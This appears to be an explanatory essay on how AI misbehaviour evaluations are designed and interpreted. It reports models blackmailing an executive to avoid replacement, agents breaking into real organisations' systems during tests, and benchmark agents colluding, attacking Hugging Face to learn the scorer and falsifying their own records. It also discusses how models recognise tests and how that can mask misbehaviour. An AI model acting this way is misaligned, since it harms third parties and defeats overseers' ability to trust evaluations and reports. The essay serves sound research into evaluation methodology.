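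Trials also become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because people no longer want to be in the group without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join. Researchers who study existing records do not need volunteers, but they still need a comparison group. Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier because many of the developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

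## Tests that an AI system may recognise as tests

AI companies also use artificial tests to judge how a system is disposed to behave, for instance whether it would harm someone to reach a goal. Unlike a falling ball in a physics experiment, a language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and the material testers give it may contain such signs. If the model then behaves differently, the artificiality of the test is one of the causes of the result. Psychologists have a similar problem with participants who guess what an experiment is about.

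A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which gives testers a better reason to imitate real use than the general complaint that a task is unnatural. But they only need to imitate what the model can detect. If they copy every other detail of a company's email system but give all the employees addresses ending in "example.com", a model could recognise the test from the addresses alone. No real person needs to read the emails the model sends, though, if it has no way to find out whether anyone does.

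### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that handled email at an invented company. In the main version, the instructions gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. Alex then read emails revealing that the company was abandoning this goal, that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with a system that shared the company's new aims, and that Johnson was having an affair. Alex could send emails without anyone's approval. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail Johnson.

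Anthropic had ruled out the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that any successor would agree with Johnson. The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave.

In a second version, the instructions gave Alex no goal, and the replacement had the same priorities as Alex but worked better. The table gives the blackmail rates for some of the models.

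| Model | Assigned goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

When the researchers removed both the goal and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, although the models could still read about the affair. The developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates provide little evidence about current ones. The rates also remain difficult to interpret.

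### Disposition, role-play or cues

At least three explanations fit the high rates in the main version:

- The model has a harmful disposition. Under enough pressure, it will harm people to protect itself or its goal, in real use as well as in tests.
- The model is playing a role. It continues a story about an AI that faces replacement, and in many such stories the AI fights back.
- The model is following cues. The testers put a threat, a secret and an email account side by side, and the model used what they had supplied. Anthropic calls this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on the stage must eventually go off.

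All three predict blackmail in this scenario, so the headline rate of 96 per cent has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to separate them. The comparisons are more informative. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed when it had no assigned goal. In another scenario, where it had the goal but faced no threat, it leaked confidential documents in 99 per cent of runs. Both results suggest that GPT-4.1 was pursuing its assigned goal without regard for anything else. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed almost as often without a goal, so an assigned goal can't explain most of its blackmail. Two models with similar rates in the main version may therefore have blackmailed for different reasons.

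The runs with neither goal nor threat count against the simplest version of the cue explanation, in which a model uses any secret it finds. They leave open the possibility that the threat is itself a cue, because the researchers removed the threat as well as the goal.

Further experiments could separate the explanations better. Testers could scatter the relevant emails among thousands of dull ones. If the model was only following cues, it should blackmail much less often, even in runs where it had found every relevant email. Testers could also describe the same conflict as a routine software change, with no character called Alex and nothing that reads like a thriller. Blackmail should then become much less common if the model was playing a role, but only somewhat less common if it was disposed to protect itself.

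### When the model wrote that the situation was real

Anthropic also checked whether the model recognised the test. It added a notice to the blackmail scenario stating that the model was either in an evaluation or in real use, and told the model to decide which before acting. The table gives the results from 500 runs with Claude Opus 4.

| What the model concluded in its written reasoning | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
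|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

These figures are evidence against one role-play explanation. If the model blackmailed people only because it took the scene for fiction, it should have done so more often when it had concluded that the scene was a test, but it did so far less often. A subtler kind of role-play could still explain the result. "This is real" may be what a character in the story would think, while "this is a test" may prompt the model to play a different character, an AI on its best behaviour.

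Anthropic suggests that its tests might therefore underestimate how often models would misbehave in real situations, but says it can't be sure, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Another reason for doubt is that all 500 runs used the same prompt, so testers didn't control what the model believed. The model may have been more likely to write that the situation was real in runs where its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. To find out whether the belief affects behaviour, testers would have to vary it themselves, for instance by adding a convincing sign of a test to a random half of the runs.

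The notice also seems to have changed the model's behaviour. The percentages imply about 59 cases of blackmail in the runs where the model called the situation real and about 21 where it called it an evaluation. Even if it blackmailed Johnson in every one of the other 69 runs, the overall rate would be only

(59 + 21 + 69) / 500 = 30 per cent,

compared with at least 86 per cent without the notice. Anthropic thinks that models may simply assume a situation is real unless someone raises the question. But if that were the whole explanation, the rate in the runs labelled real should have been close to 86 per cent instead of 55. Asking a model whether it is in a test, like asking a party guest whether she is trying to remember names, may alter what the researchers wanted to observe.

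### The comparison with talking apes

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and researchers took this as evidence of real language. Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

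Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, rarely say what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. One of their examples is a much-repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. In another study, researchers reported how often models cheated at chess, but their definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

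Summerfield and colleagues criticise the blackmail study for using a scenario that ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think the study shows that models can behave unethically, but says little about how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. Anthropic largely agrees. It wrote that it knew of no such case in real use, did not expect the scenarios to be common, and wanted to find possible dangers before they caused harm. This matches the first of Mook's uses for an artificial setting, which is to find out whether something can happen. The two groups disagree more about how to describe the behaviour. Anthropic writes that models "intentionally" choose harm, and Summerfield and colleagues doubt that the evidence supports that word.

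They also suggest running the same scenario with harmless content. A model might be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would call this a threat to humanity, yet they think the result would be formally equivalent to many findings about scheming. This would be a useful control, but the two cases are equivalent only if the harm makes no difference to the model, and whether it does is what the researchers want to find out. A model that switches desserts half the time and never blackmails anyone is safer than one that does both equally often.

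The comparison with an actor is harder to answer. An actor who plays a gangster may threaten people convincingly on stage, but we can't infer that he will threaten his neighbours. A model can also play many characters, and how it behaves as one may not predict how it behaves as another.

Summerfield and colleagues reply to several objections they expected. One is that a single example is enough when the worst case is so bad. They answer that one wrong call by a tennis player doesn't show whether she is a cheat or made a mistake. This is a fair criticism of the anecdotes, but Anthropic had repeated its scenario 100 times per model. Another objection is that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. They answer that researchers should assess evidence without regard to the consequences. They are right about what to believe, but a company can reasonably take precautions against a danger it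 thinks has only a 5 per cent chance of being real.

Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to scheme. The reply is that the risk is smaller if the model fully complies with instructions, because people can tell it what to do. Anthropic tested this by adding instructions not to endanger anyone, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent, a large improvement but far from full compliance. The instructions did not contradict the model's goal, since it could serve American interests without blackmailing anyone.

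### How researchers measure recognition

The term "evaluation awareness" covers several measurements. In one, researchers show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation. A 2025 study by Needham and others found that models did this much better than chance, and concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues object that classifying a transcript is different from recognising one's own situation. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

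That distinction is sound, but the ability still matters because a model that can classify a transcript as a test or not has the information it would need to behave differently in a test. Researchers can investigate whether it uses this information without deciding whether the model is aware of anything.

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. A rise like this can make a model look better behaved than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 55.1 per cent of runs that it takes for real and 6.5 per cent of those that it takes for tests, as Claude Opus 4 did after reading the notice. With recognition at 2 per cent, the rate of misbehaviour would be

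0.98 × 55.1 + 0.02 × 6.5 = 54.1 per cent.

With recognition at 20.6 per cent, it would be

0.794 × 55.1 + 0.206 × 6.5 = 45.1 per cent.

The developers would see a fall of nine points, though the model's behaviour in real use would not have changed. The figures come from different models and only illustrate the effect. They also rest on the assumption that a model which doesn't mention a test hasn't recognised one. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models often use a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it.

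Measuring whether a model recognises tests also requires measuring how often it mistakes real use for a test. Claude Opus 4 concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8 per cent of runs. If it would conclude this just as often about genuine company email, it cannot tell tests from real use. Anthropic's experiment used only an invented company, so it could not check for this, whereas Needham's study included transcripts of ordinary conversations.

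### Real targets during a test

In 2026, models mistook real organisations for parts of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into an invented organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

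The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs against one company, eventually wrote that the company's systems were real. It continued in all four.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems.
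- A newer internal model broke into one company's system, worked out that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Most of the time, these models seem to have believed that the targets were part of the exercise, as they had been told. The targets looked realistic, but exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, so this was not evidence that the targets were real. It is less clear what Opus 4.7 believed. Anthropic says in its analysis that the model carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but in its more detailed account it reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

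Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that it did not run a controlled comparison. That warning is needed because the three models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and the two newer ones account for only one run each. Anthropic also calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The false instructions support this conclusion, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. It concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

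False instructions about the internet cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

The incidents make the comparison with an actor less reassuring. Actors know when they are on stage, but a model has to work out whether it is in a test from the information it receives, and these models sometimes got it wrong. A model that does harm because it believes it is playing a part still does real harm. More lifelike tests may add to this danger, because a model that has more trouble telling tests from real situations can more easily mistake a real situation for a test.

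### Agents who wanted to pass

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a benchmark in which AI agents had to break into test programs through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined some 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

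These agents had not mistaken Hugging Face for one of their assigned targets. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, METR found strong evidence that agents often described their actions as unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but ethical doubts very rarely stopped an agent.

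The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents who began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of those. Within hours they could produce the answers that would have earned a pass, but they did not use them because they believed a scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had no such check. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents who joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it.

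Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people less often when it concluded that it was in a test, but OpenAI's agents broke into a real company to pass one. Developers therefore can't assume that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test, and they can't correct their results by adding a fixed amount for possible hidden misbehaviour.

Part of the criticism of contrived stories also doesn't apply to this attack, because nobody had written a scenario that left an attack on Hugging Face as the only way to succeed, and the victim was real. But the agents' task was to break into software, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against such conduct, and messages from other agents may have looked like instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in certain cases. Cues could therefore explain the attack, as could a harmful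 disposition.

### What the records can settle

The records are good evidence of what the agents did. METR estimates that the agents whose records it had were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on their shared message board. Most of the records were missing small parts, so METR thinks they contain a little over 90 per cent of that activity. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records, each agent altering its own to deceive the scorer it imagined. These falsifications were all small and obvious trials, though METR could have missed more skilful ones.

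The agents' written reasons are weaker evidence, since a model's reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions. The records were also far too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on that same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled its researchers.

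Even perfect records would not show what the same agents would have done with solvable tasks, or without messages from other agents. To find out, researchers would have to run the model again under those conditions and compare the results. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and to analyse their training data. In this case they could not, because about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.
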